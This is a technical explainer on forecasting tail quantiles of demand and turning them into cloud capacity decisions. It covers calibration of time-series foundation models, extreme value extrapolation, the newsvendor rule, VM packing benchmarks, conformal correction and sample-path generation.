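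| Model | Source of the P99 | Outcomes above the P95 | Outcomes above the P99 | Outcomes between P10 and P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha | Flat extrapolation | 11.1% | 11.1% | 79.8% |
| t0-alpha | Exponential tail | 6.3% | 2.4% | 79.8% |
| TiRex | Flat extrapolation | 10.7% | 10.7% | 79.4% |
| Chronos-2 | Trained level | 5.3% | 1.6% | 74.4% |
| Toto 1.0 | Student-t mixture | 7.0% | 2.4% | 78.3% |

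The model trained on the 0.99 level came closest to the target there, so pinball loss at a far level can work in a large pretrained model, despite the variance calculation above. However, that model's central intervals were the least accurate, and its P10 was too high, with 15.8% of outcomes below it. Toto's likelihood-trained mixture and t0-alpha's extrapolated quantile head were equally calibrated at P99, with similar pinball losses of 0.112 and 0.114. At level 0.01, t0-alpha with exponential tails had a loss of 0.048, compared with 0.071 to 0.072 for the other three models.

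Even leaving out flat extrapolation, all these P99 forecasts were too low, and outcomes exceeded them 1.6 to 2.4 times as often as they should. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so the table compares whole systems, and 12 tasks are a small sample. However, the exponential tail takes much less compute, because it is a formula applied to numbers that the model already outputs, while sampling from Toto took about two hours on these tasks.

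### Calibration from P1 to P99

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) covers more data but tests fewer ways of predicting the tail. It extends its decile comparison to levels between 0.01 and 0.99 for one model of each output type, on 42 dataset configurations. The models are Moirai-Base (mixture head), Chronos-2, the original Chronos (binned output) and Sundial (whole sample paths). The table gives the average gap between stated and observed probability in percentage points, measured separately at each forecast step.

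| Quantile | Moirai-Base (mixture) | Chronos-2 (quantiles) | Chronos (bins) | Sundial (sample paths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 8.7 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| P90 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| P95 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| P99 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

The mixture trained by likelihood and Chronos-2, whose head is trained by pinball loss, are about equally calibrated at every level. Chronos and Sundial are much worse. Chronos is also trained by a kind of likelihood, so the loss alone doesn't explain the difference. Sampling noise doesn't explain it either, because the three models other than Chronos-2 used 500 samples per forecast, and smaller samples gave similar errors on the study's overall measures.

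For a planner, the shrinking errors of the two better models are weaker evidence than the study suggests that conclusions from the deciles carry over to the tails. At P90, an error of 4.2 points is less than half of the 10% chance of exceeding the forecast. At P99, an error of 0.9 points is almost as large as the 1% chance itself, so outcomes could exceed the forecast about twice as often as they should, or almost never. Part of this error is random, since even a perfect P99, checked against 200 independent outcomes, would show an average error of about 0.5 points. Few datasets contain enough extreme outcomes to verify a P99 precisely.

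Recalibrating a forecast on held-out data has the same extrapolation problem. Recalibration measures how often outcomes fall below each stated quantile, then relabels the quantiles to match. Averaged over the four models, the P99's coverage error was 5.3 points without recalibration. Isotonic recalibration, which fits any increasing map from stated to observed probabilities, cut the error to 1.7 points when the fit included the tail levels. Fitting only the deciles raised it to 10.6 points, because the map is flat beyond its last fitted level and the P99 received the P90's correction. These figures pool all forecast steps, so they differ somewhat from those in the table.

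When fitted to the deciles alone, Platt scaling did much better than isotonic recalibration, with an error of 2.7 points. It assumes a linear relation between the log-odds of the stated and observed probabilities, so it can extrapolate into the tail. Isotonic recalibration had the lower error when the tail levels were available for fitting.

### Extreme value methods

Extreme value theory provides a more general rule for extending a tail. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, build on a result that covers most standard continuous distributions. Above a high threshold u, the excess over u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape γ. If p is the chance of exceeding u, a quantile beyond the threshold is

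Q(τ) ≈ u + (σ/γ) [ ((1 − τ)/p)^(−γ) − 1 ]

As γ approaches zero, this becomes the exponential tail, which Meyer and colleagues started at the P90. A positive γ gives a heavier tail, and for a Student-t, γ equals 1 divided by the degrees of freedom. A negative γ gives a tail with an upper limit, as with demand on a service that has a fixed number of users.

With a P90 threshold of 140 and a scale of 25, the shape parameter has a moderate effect on the P99 and a large effect on the P99.9.

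| Shape γ | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P99 | 182 | 198 | 223 |
| P99.9 | 202 | 255 | 388 |

The shape is also the hardest parameter to estimate. With k independent readings above the threshold, its standard error is about (1 + γ)/√k. A thousand hours contain 100 readings above their P90, so if the true shape is 0, the standard error is 0.1. Even if the scale is known, the P99.9 ranges from 215 to 329 for shapes within two standard errors of 0.

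The choice of threshold trades bias against variance. The generalised Pareto is only an approximation at any fixed threshold, and raising the threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer readings. Time series are harder still because extremes cluster, with one busy hour often following another. If high readings always came in pairs, the variance of the estimated shape would double. Carl and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian analysis, which treats the readings as independent, gives intervals with the wrong coverage when extremes cluster, and they derive a correction.

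Their method also works for forecasts that change from hour to hour. It uses a first model to predict each hour's centre and scale, then fits the generalised Pareto to the standardised errors. Every hour then contributes to the tail estimate, which eases the shortage of data within each group of similar hours. However, the method assumes that the standardised errors follow the same distribution at all times. Carl and colleagues apply the methods to US interest rates and Swiss electricity demand.

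### Heavier tails at the expense of the centre

Another option is to train the forecaster with a heavy-tailed distribution from the start. *DeepLévy* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses mixtures of Lévy stable distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian as a limiting case. For every other member, the chance of exceeding a large value y falls roughly as y^(−α), with α below 2, so the variance is infinite. These distributions generally have no density formula, which rules out ordinary likelihood training.

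The network instead minimises a distance between characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a forecast is the expected value of e^(iωX) at each frequency ω, where X is drawn from the forecast, and for a single outcome y it is e^(iωy). Yang and colleagues sum the squared differences over a grid of frequencies, with less weight on high ones. CRPS is the same kind of distance with weights proportional to 1/ω², so this is another way to train a full distribution without likelihood.

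The table averages the model's test results over five random seeds and three datasets: Bitcoin returns, Covid-19 cases and simulated stable data. Tail-CRPS scores only the extreme part of the distribution.

| Distribution | CRPS | Tail-CRPS | Coverage at level 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.317 | 0.583 | 0.932 |
| Student-t | 0.271 | 0.502 | 0.954 |
| Mixture of three Student-t | 0.266 | 0.479 | 0.965 |
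| DeepLévy mixture | 0.293 | 0.461 | 0.976 |

The stable mixture had the best tail scores, but its overall CRPS was 10% worse than that of the Student-t mixture. Also, 2.4% of outcomes fell outside its 0.995 coverage level, nearly five times the intended 0.5%. Switching from a Gaussian to a Student-t mixture gave most of the tail improvement and also improved the centre.

The test conditions favoured the stable model. Yang and colleagues chose test segments with heavy tails from the two real datasets, and the simulated data came from the model's own family. Their version of Tail-CRPS has integration limits that depend on the forecast, so it may not be a proper score. None of the baselines had a quantile head. The stable model's tails are also very heavy. Yang and colleagues cap α at 1.95, so its generalised Pareto shape is always above 0.5, compared with 0.33 for a Student-t with three degrees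 of freedom. If a server's demand has a physical limit, the model could predict a P99.9 far above it.

### Borrowing strength from other series

A model can also learn about rare events in one series from many related ones. In *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026) fitted a factor model to 116 monthly US economic and financial series from 1973 to 2023. Seven common factors drive all the series, and each factor's level can move together with its volatility. When financial conditions worsen and volatility rises at the same time, the lower tail of industrial production stretches much further than the upper tail, even though the individual shocks are Gaussian.

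The benchmark for the factor model was a set of separate quantile regressions for each series, which predict the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles from the current value and an index of financial conditions. A skewed Student-t distribution is then fitted to the four percentiles. On a CRPS with extra weight on the relevant tail, the factor model did as well or better on 80 of the 116 series. It had the better score on 22 of 24 inflation series and 26 of 32 financial series, while the two methods were about equal on measures of growth.

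Most of this comparison is in-sample, which can favour the more flexible model. However, the rankings were broadly similar in forecasts of selected series from 2007 to 2019. The score also stops at the 95th percentile, so it doesn't test P99 forecasts. Where the factor model's tails were miscalibrated, they were too wide, so fewer outcomes than expected fell in them.

The advantage can't be attributed to likelihood alone, because the quantile regressions were each fitted to a single series, and quantile regression also improves when it shares data across series. Huber, Poon and Zhu (2026), in *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk*, studied economic growth in 33 countries from 1979 to 2023. Each country has at most 180 quarters of data, so only about nine lie below its 5th percentile. A model that pulled the countries' coefficients towards a common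 pattern reduced the loss of one-quarter-ahead tail forecasts by about 34%, compared with fitting a separate quantile regression to each country.

### Why quantiles cross in the tail

Quantile crossing is another problem when data are scarce. Separately fitted quantile lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. If they cross within the range of the inputs, the forecast for a higher quantile falls below the forecast for a lower one in some hours.

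Predicted quantiles are more likely to cross in the tail because estimation errors there are larger relative to the distance between quantiles. For Gaussian noise, the P50 and P60 are 0.25 standard deviations apart and the P98 and P99 are 0.27 apart, but the error in the estimated distance is about 3.5 times as large for the P98 and P99. With 10,000 readings and 50 coefficients in each linear fit, the predicted P98 and P99 would cross at roughly 7% of typical inputs, while the P50 and P60 would almost never cross. These estimates come from large-sample formulas with constant noise, so they are only a rough guide for a neural network.

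Sorting the outputs, as Toto 2.0 does, is the simplest repair. It can only help the training score. Suppose the forecast at a lower level a is u, the forecast at a higher level b is v, and u is greater than v. Swapping the two lowers the sum of their pinball losses by exactly

(b − a)(u − v)

whatever the outcome turns out to be. If a model gives a P80 of 130 and a P90 of 120, sorting saves 0.1 × 10 = 1 on every possible outcome. Sorting restores the order but adds no information, so a noisy P99 stays noisy.

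Meyer and colleagues make quantile crossing impossible. Their network outputs the P10 directly and computes each higher quantile by adding a positive increment to the one below it. The increment is the softplus, log(1 + e^r), of the network's raw output r. Quantiles from a distribution head cannot cross either, because they all come from a single distribution.

Huber and colleagues use a softer constraint. They rescale the inputs to be non-negative and require each coefficient in the pattern common to all countries to rise with the quantile level. The sum of inputs times coefficients then rises too, so the common forecasts can't cross. Each country's coefficients may deviate from this pattern, but the deviations vary smoothly across levels, so the better-estimated quantiles near the centre help stabilize those in the tail. An individual country's forecasts can still cross, but this becomes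 less likely as its coefficients approach the common pattern.

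## How are high quantiles used to plan capacity?

A planner has to turn a forecast into one number, such as how many requests per second a server should be able to handle. The right number depends on the costs of having too little and too much capacity. The newsvendor rule converts these two costs into a quantile level. The rule is named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

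### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 per hour whether or not anyone uses it, and a unit of demand earns 10 if the operator can serve it. A unit of surplus then wastes 1. A unit of shortage loses a profit of 9, because serving it would have earned 10 and cost 1. If c_u is the cost per unit of shortage, c_o the cost per unit of surplus, D the demand and C the capacity, the cost for the hour is

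cost = c_u max(D − C, 0) + c_o max(C − D, 0)

Adding a little capacity costs c_o per unit when demand is below C, which has probability F(C), and saves c_u per unit when demand is above it. The expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

F(C) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If each unit of shortage costs c_u = 9 and each unit of unused capacity costs c_o = 1, the capacity with the lowest expected cost is the 0.9 quantile of demand. This is because the planner's cost equals the pinball loss at that quantile multiplied by c_u + c_o, which is 10 here. A model with a 5% lower average pinball loss at P90 therefore lowers this planner's expected cost by 5%.

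For Gaussian demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the expected cost per hour is 79.8 if the planner provisions for the median, 35.1 for the P90 and 47.2 for the P99.

The rule also covers capacity that stays fixed over many hours with different demand distributions. The average of F(C) over those hours must then equal the same ratio, so the best capacity is a quantile of the demand pooled across all the hours. *Shaved Ice* (Stokely, Nadgir and colleagues, 2025) describes such a decision at Snowflake, a data company that rents virtual machines from cloud providers. Renting on demand costs on average 2.1 times as much as a three-year commitment, but Snowflake pays for the commitment even when it doesn't need the machines.

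Their formula weights each machine-hour of demand above the commitment by 2.1 and each unused machine-hour by 1, so it is lowest when the commitment is set at the 68th percentile of hourly demand (2.1/3.1). However, the formula leaves out the cost of the committed machine-hours that Snowflake uses. In the newsvendor rule, the shortage cost is the extra cost of not having had the unit. A machine rented on demand for 2.1 would have cost 1 under a commitment, so the shortage cost is 1.1. Total spending is therefore lowest at the 52nd percentile (1.1/2.1).

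### When the rule fails

Planners usually know the cost of an idle server but not the cost of a slow page or a lost customer, so many choose a service target instead of estimating the cost of a shortage. The target still implies a ratio between the costs of shortage and surplus. Provisioning for the P99 minimizes expected cost only if a unit of shortage costs 99 times as much as a unit of surplus, and for the P99.9 the ratio is 999.

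A small error in the ratio adds little to the cost, but a large one can more than double it. If the true ratio for the Gaussian server is 19 to 1, the best choice is the P95, which costs 41.3 per hour. The P90 costs 44.6, or 8% more. If the true ratio is 99 to 1, the P90 costs 120 per hour and the P99 costs 53.

The rule also assumes that each unit of shortage costs the same, but a contract may instead set a flat penalty for any shortage. Suppose the penalty is 100, a unit of surplus still costs 1, and demand is Gaussian. The cheapest capacity is then the P95 if the standard deviation is 10, the P90 if it is 20, and the P77 if it is 40. The best quantile level falls as demand becomes more spread out because each extra unit of capacity reduces the chance of a shortage by less.

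In other cases, damage grows faster than the shortfall, as when a slightly overloaded server responds slowly but a badly overloaded one fails. Suppose demand is 100 in 95% of hours and jumps to a peak in the other 5%. Each unit of surplus capacity costs 1, and a shortfall of s units costs 0.5s². The cheapest capacity is then 19 below the peak, which is 131 for a peak of 150 and 381 for a peak of 400. The P90 is 100 in both cases, so even a perfect P90 forecast is not enough to choose the capacity. The planner needs the shape of the tail, from a distribution head or an extrapolation rule.

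Snowflake can add to its commitments at any time but can't normally reduce them, so Stokely and colleagues forecast demand for a year, compute the best commitment level for each horizon from 1 to 52 weeks, and buy only up to the lowest of these levels. In one example from December 2023, the best level was 79 machines for the coming week but 72.4 for the coming two weeks, because demand falls over Christmas. Committing to 72.4 instead of 79 reduced the forecast cost of the two weeks from $28,173 to $27,755.

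### Does it help to train on the quantile a planner will use?

Liu and colleagues argue that pinball loss is better for planning because it optimises the quantile the planner will use. However, a distribution head that has learned the correct distribution also gives the correct P90, and training it by likelihood can lead to slightly lower planning costs. With 200 readings of Gaussian demand at a scale of 20, error in the estimated P90 adds about 0.26 to the expected hourly cost of 35.1 when the P90 is estimated by pinball loss, and about 0.16 when it is computed from a Gaussian fitted by likelihood. Both increases are below 1%.

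Training directly with pinball loss helps when the assumed family is wrong. In the earlier example of Student-t demand with three degrees of freedom, the Gaussian fitted by likelihood gave a P90 of 126 instead of 119. This raises the planner's cost by 5%, from 33.6 to 35.2. Training with pinball loss on 200 readings would add only about 0.25 to the 33.6. A Student-t or mixture head would remove most of this advantage.

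A network with limited capacity or data also can't fit every quantile of every series perfectly, so the loss affects which errors remain. The P90 has little influence in the nine-decile loss. For a Gaussian outcome, it contributes only 6% of the expected loss, because the minimum pinball loss is smaller towards the tails. Multiplying its weight by five would raise that share to about 25%. Liu and colleagues note that developers can give some levels more weight, but recommend equal weights by default and publish no results for any others.

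Weighting the quantile levels differently doesn't change the target for any of them, so the weights make no difference to a network that can reach all nine targets. If the network can't, the weights shift error from some levels to others. Suppose the model can only output a Gaussian with a fixed mean of 100, and demand follows the Student-t above. Training on the P90 alone gives the correct P90 of 119, but it shrinks the scale to 14.8 and puts the P99 at 134, when the true value is 152. Likelihood training puts the P99 at 147. Tuning the model to one level could therefore be a mistake for a planner who may later need another.

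### Evidence from packing virtual machines

The most direct test of quantile choice comes from *CloudCons* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses processor demand from Huawei, Microsoft and Google data centres. A model forecasts each virtual machine's demand for the next 24 hours. An algorithm then assigns the virtual machines to as few physical machines as possible while keeping the summed forecasts within each physical machine's capacity at every hour. The benchmark records the average utilisation of the physical machines and the violation rate, which is the share of hours in which actual demand exceeded capacity.

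More accurate forecasts did not reliably lead to better decisions. The table shows results for one of two Google datasets, in which demand follows a regular daily cycle. AutoETS is a classical statistical method, DeepAR is an older neural forecaster, and the other three are foundation models.

| Model | CRPS | Utilisation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoETS | 0.660 | 63.7% | 3.8% |
| DeepAR | 0.451 | 63.7% | 4.2% |
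| Moirai 2.0 | 0.336 | 63.7% | 8.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.341 | 66.7% | 10.6% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.333 | 67.5% | 11.8% |

Moirai 2.0 had about half the CRPS of AutoETS, but more than twice the violation rate at the same utilisation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher violation rate to Moirai 2.0 underestimating peaks in combined demand. The comparison is not exact, because the accuracy scores cover several time resolutions and the packing test covers only hourly data. The packing test on this dataset also used only 68 virtual machines and 25 overlapping windows from the same two days.

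Another reason for the mismatch is that the algorithm packed the machines using point forecasts, while CRPS scores the whole distribution. Adding medians can give a badly misleading total. Suppose ten virtual machines are each idle 60% of the time and otherwise use a fifth of a physical machine, independently of each other. Every median is zero, so the algorithm would place all ten on one machine, and the predicted load would be zero. Their average load is 80% of the machine's capacity, and they overload it 17% of the time.

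Zhang and colleagues then replaced the point forecast with each decile in turn, using a simple packing algorithm similar to those in production systems. Higher quantiles reduced both utilisation and violations. No model kept violations below 1% at quantiles under 0.8, and only a few did at 0.8. On the Huawei and Microsoft data, moving to a higher quantile cut violations considerably with little loss of utilisation. Zhang and colleagues recommend quantiles between 0.4 and 0.6 for services where cost matters most and at least 0.8 for critical ones.

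The recommended levels of 0.4 to 0.6 are hard to justify as minimizing cost, because the benchmark assigns no cost to violations. For a single service, the newsvendor rule would give these levels only if a shortage cost between two-thirds and one and a half times as much as a surplus. The sweep does show that forecasting many quantiles is useful, since the planner could change the level without retraining the model.

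The benchmark also compared uncertainty estimates for whole physical machines, using intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes. On the Microsoft data, the intervals from Toto 1.0, a mixture model trained with a likelihood loss, contained 99.5% of outcomes but were more than five times as wide as Chronos-2's. A planner who provisioned for the top of Toto's intervals would waste a lot of capacity. The quantile models, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0, were slightly overconfident on the same data. Their intervals contained 92.1% and 93.3% of outcomes, and Moirai 2.0's were only slightly wider than Chronos-2's.

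### Spare machines and machine sizes

Snowflake uses a cost of the newsvendor form to decide how many idle virtual machines to keep ready. A cloud provider can take minutes to start a new machine, but Snowflake's customers expect more computing power in under a second. If d is the number of machines that customers request and ŷ the size of the pool, the cost is

p_o max(0, ŷ − d) + p_u max(0, d − ŷ)

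where p_o and p_u are the penalties for each surplus and each missing machine. A forecaster that minimises this cost learns the quantile at level p_u/(p_u + p_o), which is exactly the direct training that Liu and colleagues recommend. Stokely and colleagues don't report the penalties, and p_u has to put a price on customers' waiting time.

In one comparison, popular forecasting methods based on a single series performed similarly and differed mainly in how fast they adapted to changes in demand. Neither fast nor slow adaptation was clearly better, because a sudden change may be a new workload or a one-off event. Adding other data improved the forecasts.

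Choosing the size of a virtual machine is a longer-term decision, for which planners often combine a high quantile with a safety margin. *CLOUDADV* (Bell, Carfi and colleagues, 2026) takes the larger of the past and forecast P95 of processor use and requires that it fill no more than 85% of the new machine's processor capacity. The limit for memory is 80%. The system picks the cheapest suitable size, and a language model writes the recommendation for an engineer to review.

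For seven production machines, the recommendations cut the simulated monthly cost from $1,503 to $708. Part of the saving came from switching to cheaper machine families rather than smaller machines. Demand exceeded the recommended capacity in at most 1.5% of minutes, or about two and a half hours a week. This check used almost the whole 196-day record, including data used to make the recommendations, so future shortfalls could be more frequent.

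The shortfalls were rare but sometimes large. After the system halved one machine's processor count, demand exceeded capacity in fewer than 0.1% of minutes, but in the worst 5% of those minutes it exceeded capacity by at least 85.6 percentage points. Neither the P95 nor the exceedance rate measures the size of a shortfall. A penalty that grows with that size would weigh heavily against halving the processor count.

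Majd, Cheng and Pahlevan (2026), in *Right-sizing Recommendations (RSR)*, propose stricter limits, with the P99 of processor use below 70% of the smaller machine's capacity and peak memory use below 60%. They compared seven machine learning methods on processor data from Microsoft's cloud. Linear regression most often had the lowest point-forecast error, but two methods based on decision trees were best at predicting the upper limit of demand, so the most accurate point forecaster was again not the best for planning. Before training, though, they smoothed the data and clipped unusual spikes. If those spikes were real demand, the predicted upper limits are too low.

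### Correcting a quantile with past errors

Conformal prediction, which corrects a forecast using its errors on held-out data, has an exact rule for the size of the correction. Let s be the amount by which each past outcome exceeded its forecast, which is negative when the forecast was too high. To allow a shortage with probability α, the planner sorts the n past values of s and adds the one at rank

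⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

to the new forecast, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 past errors and α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The capacity is then sufficient with probability of at least 90% if past and future errors are exchangeable.

The rank can't be larger than n, so the method needs at least 1/α − 1 past errors. A P90 needs 9, a P99 needs 99, and a P99.9 needs 999, or about six weeks of hourly data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Joint SLA Admission and Risk Allocation for Cloud Resource Provisioning* that errors in neighbouring hours are often similar, so a long record is less informative than the same number of independent errors. They reduce n to an effective number of independent errors before deciding whether the history is long enough.

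The conformal guarantee holds for any starting forecast, but the choice of forecast still matters. Suppose the model can now distinguish the earlier server's quiet hours, when demand has a scale of 10, from its volatile hours, when the scale is 40. Adding a single conformal margin of 34 to the mean covers 90% of hours overall, but nearly 100% of the quiet hours and only 80% of the volatile ones. A correct P90 forecast has a margin of 13 in quiet hours and 51 in volatile ones. If the planner applies the conformal correction to the P90 forecast instead, the margin still varies from hour to hour, and the correction only has to remove the remaining error.

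Xu and colleagues use the method to reserve processor and memory capacity together, so that hours with a shortage of either make up at most 5% of the total. Their controller divides the 5% between the two resources and picks the cheapest division that the history supports. If the history supports none, it uses a simpler rule tuned on the same data. In simulations with 192 hours of past errors, the controller had a shortage rate of 4.77%, compared with 5.80% when the simpler rule was always used, and its cost was 4% higher.

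The cost rose partly because the service target requires more capacity than the stated costs justify. In these simulations, a unit of shortage costs five times as much as a unit of surplus, so the newsvendor rule gives the 83rd percentile for each resource, but dividing the 5% equally requires the 97.5th. Either the target is too strict or a shortage costs more than the simulations assume. A test on real data, from a trace of 500 virtual machines, covered only five periods, too few to show whether the controller reduced shortages.

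The best quantile can also change during the day. *BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes copies of a service, for services that may miss their performance target for, say, 5% of requests over a fixed period. The autoscaler treats the 5% as a budget. It forecasts peak demand over the next few minutes and multiplies it by a factor taken from past ratios of actual to forecast peaks. It picks a lower quantile of those ratios when plenty of the budget remains and a higher one when the budget is nearly gone. During a late burst in one 24-hour test, it lowered the accepted chance of demand exceeding the scaled forecast from 31.7% to 12.8%, moving from about the P68 to the P87.

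The simulations covered five services, two kinds of performance target and two levels of strictness, for 20 combinations in all. BACC met the target in all 20, compared with 16 for the standard Kubernetes autoscaler and 12 for OptScaler, a predictive method that assumes Gaussian errors and a fixed confidence level. The table shows results for the service with the most irregular demand, with response time as the performance measure.

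| Autoscaler | Violations, 5% allowed | Average copies | Violations, 1% allowed | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 9.96% | 4.3 | 3.10% | 7.4 |
| OptScaler | 8.18% | 4.6 | 7.63% | 4.8 |
| BACC | 3.95% | 6.8 | 0.78% | 8.2 |

Raising OptScaler's confidence level from 95% to 99% added only 0.2 copies and barely reduced violations, as expected if a Gaussian was used for errors with much heavier tails. OptScaler has no public code, so the researchers reimplemented it from its published description. BACC used the same ARIMA forecasts as OptScaler, and all 20 of its results stayed within the targets when Chronos-2 forecasts replaced them. For these services, correcting the forecast with past errors and adjusting the quantile to the budget mattered more than the choice of forecaster.

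### What hourly quantiles can't answer

Hourly P90s don't show how demand in different hours moves together. Suppose demand in each of 24 hours is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, so every hourly P90 is 112.8. The table compares independent hours with perfectly correlated hours, where demand on any given day is the same in all 24 hours.

| | Independent hours | Fully dependent hours |
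|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one hour exceeds its P90 | 92% | 10% |
| P90 of the daily total | 2,463 | 2,708 |
| P90 of the daily peak | 126 | 113 |

The hourly forecasts are the same in both columns and perfectly calibrated. The hourly P90s sum to 2,708, which equals the P90 of the total only when the hours are fully dependent. Real demand usually falls between independence and full dependence. If the correlation is 0.9 between consecutive hours and is multiplied by 0.9 for each additional hour of separation, the P90 of the total is 2,618.

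*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many joint distributions share the same hourly distributions but give different answers to questions about several hours together, such as the daily total. This limitation applies whether the model is trained with pinball loss or NLL. A separate Student-t mixture for each hour is no more informative about the daily total than nine quantiles per hour.

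Hourly quantiles are enough when costs add up hour by hour. In both columns, demand exceeds the P90 in an average of 2.4 hours a day, and the newsvendor rule gives a capacity of 112.8. Dependence between hours matters when the cost depends on many hours together, as with a penalty for any day that has a shortage, a monthly data allowance, or a disk that fills up over several weeks.

For the peak, a planner can avoid the problem with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed risk among the hours. To keep the chance of any shortage in a day below 10%, each hour gets 10%/24, or 0.42%, so the planner needs each hour's 0.9958 quantile, which is 126 here. The method holds under any dependence, but it over-provisions by 13 if the hours are fully dependent. It also needs a quantile far above the P90, the highest level a decile head is trained on. BACC avoids both difficulties by correcting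 its forecast of the peak directly, which works when the planner needs only the peak.

The same problem arises when planners add up different services. Suppose 20 virtual machines with identical normal demand share a physical machine whose capacity equals the sum of their P80s. Their total demand exceeds capacity about 0.01% of the time if their demands are independent, and 20% of the time if they rise and fall together. In CloudCons, most models still had violation rates above 1% at the 0.8 level, so demand was probably far from independent, the forecasts were poor, or both.

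### Producing sample paths

A sample path is one simulated future for the whole horizon. Given 1,000 paths for tomorrow, a planner adds up the hourly values in each path and takes the 900th smallest total as the P90 of the daily total. The same paths give the P90 of the peak, and paths that run through Friday give the chance that a disk fills by then. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that paths can be turned into hourly quantiles without further assumptions, but turning hourly quantiles into paths requires an assumption about how the hours depend on each other.

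A copula, a function that links separate distributions into a joint one, can add dependence afterwards. With a Gaussian copula, the program draws 24 correlated standard normal numbers, one for each hour, converts each into a probability between 0 and 1, and looks up that hour's quantile at that probability. This works with either kind of head, but a quantile head also needs a rule for probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1. The planner has to estimate the correlations from past forecast errors, and any mistake in them directly affects the total.

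Autoregressive models can generate the dependence themselves, because they forecast a block of future steps, append a value for each step to the history and forecast the next block. The result depends on the appended values. Suppose demand is now 100 and changes each hour by an independent normal amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The table gives the P90 for each of the next four hours, assuming the model outputs the nine exact deciles of the next hour's demand.

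| Method | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True P90 | 113 | 118 | 122 | 126 |
| Append the median | 113 | 113 | 113 | 113 |
| Expand and collapse | 113 | 114 | 116 | 116 |

Appending the median treats the forecast as observed data, so the uncertainty resets with each block. According to Adler and colleagues, TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt append either the median or the mean.

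Moirai 2.0 uses the expand-and-collapse method. The model first predicts nine quantiles for the next step. The program makes nine copies of the history, appends a different quantile to each, and runs the model on all nine, which produces 9 × 9 = 81 candidate values for the following step. The program takes the nine deciles of these values as the forecast for that step, appends one to each history, and repeats. The method carries some uncertainty forward, which helped in the Moirai 2.0 ablation.

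In the example, the expand-and-collapse P90 stops growing after three hours because nine equally weighted deciles leave out the tails. The deciles have only 60% of the variance of the normal distribution they represent, so the program loses 40% of the variance at every collapse. Moirai 2.0 forecasts many steps at once, so it collapses far less often than in this example.

The program returns nine quantiles for each step rather than a set of sample paths. Joining each quantile across steps gives nine series, but these are not typical futures, since one of them is the P90 at every step. A planner therefore can't compute the P90 of a daily total from them.

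Sampling produces paths. The program draws a random value from the forecast distribution, appends it to the history, forecasts again, and repeats the whole process many times. The first Toto model used this method with its mixture head. With a quantile head, the program draws a random level between 0 and 1 and interpolates between the neighbouring quantiles. If it returns the P90 for every level above 0.9 and the P10 for every level below 0.1, the draws have only 69% of the correct variance, and the P90 after four hours in the example is about 122 instead of 126.

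Even sampled paths can miss part of the dependence between steps. A model that forecasts 64 steps at once usually gives a separate distribution for each step. If the program samples each step independently, the values within a block are related only through their shared history. For the day with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive hours, sampling all 24 hours as one block this way would give a P90 of 2,463 for the total instead of 2,618. Sampling one step at a time and feeding each value back into the model avoids this but requires many more model runs.

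Adler and colleagues compared expand-and-collapse with sampling on 256-step forecasts, using models with quantile heads on four datasets. They varied the block length, which is the number of steps the model forecasts at once, and drew 100 paths for sampling. Sampling was generally better calibrated at the same block length. Both methods were overconfident, and more so with shorter blocks. With expand-and-collapse and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes inside the predicted intervals was often over 15 percentage points too low, on average. This agrees with the example, since shorter blocks require more collapses.

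Sampling required 100 runs of the model for each block, compared with nine for expand-and-collapse. TiRex and YingLong, two models that can forecast all 256 steps without feeding their own predictions back, needed less computation than either method and tended to be better calibrated. But they output only quantiles for each step, so a planner who needs totals or peaks would have to add a copula.

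These calibration results all concern single time steps. Adler and colleagues did not test whether the sampled paths give correct probabilities for totals, peaks or threshold crossings. Paths can be calibrated at every step and still give badly wrong probabilities for totals. A planner can test the totals on past data by counting how often the actual daily total exceeded the P90 computed from the paths.
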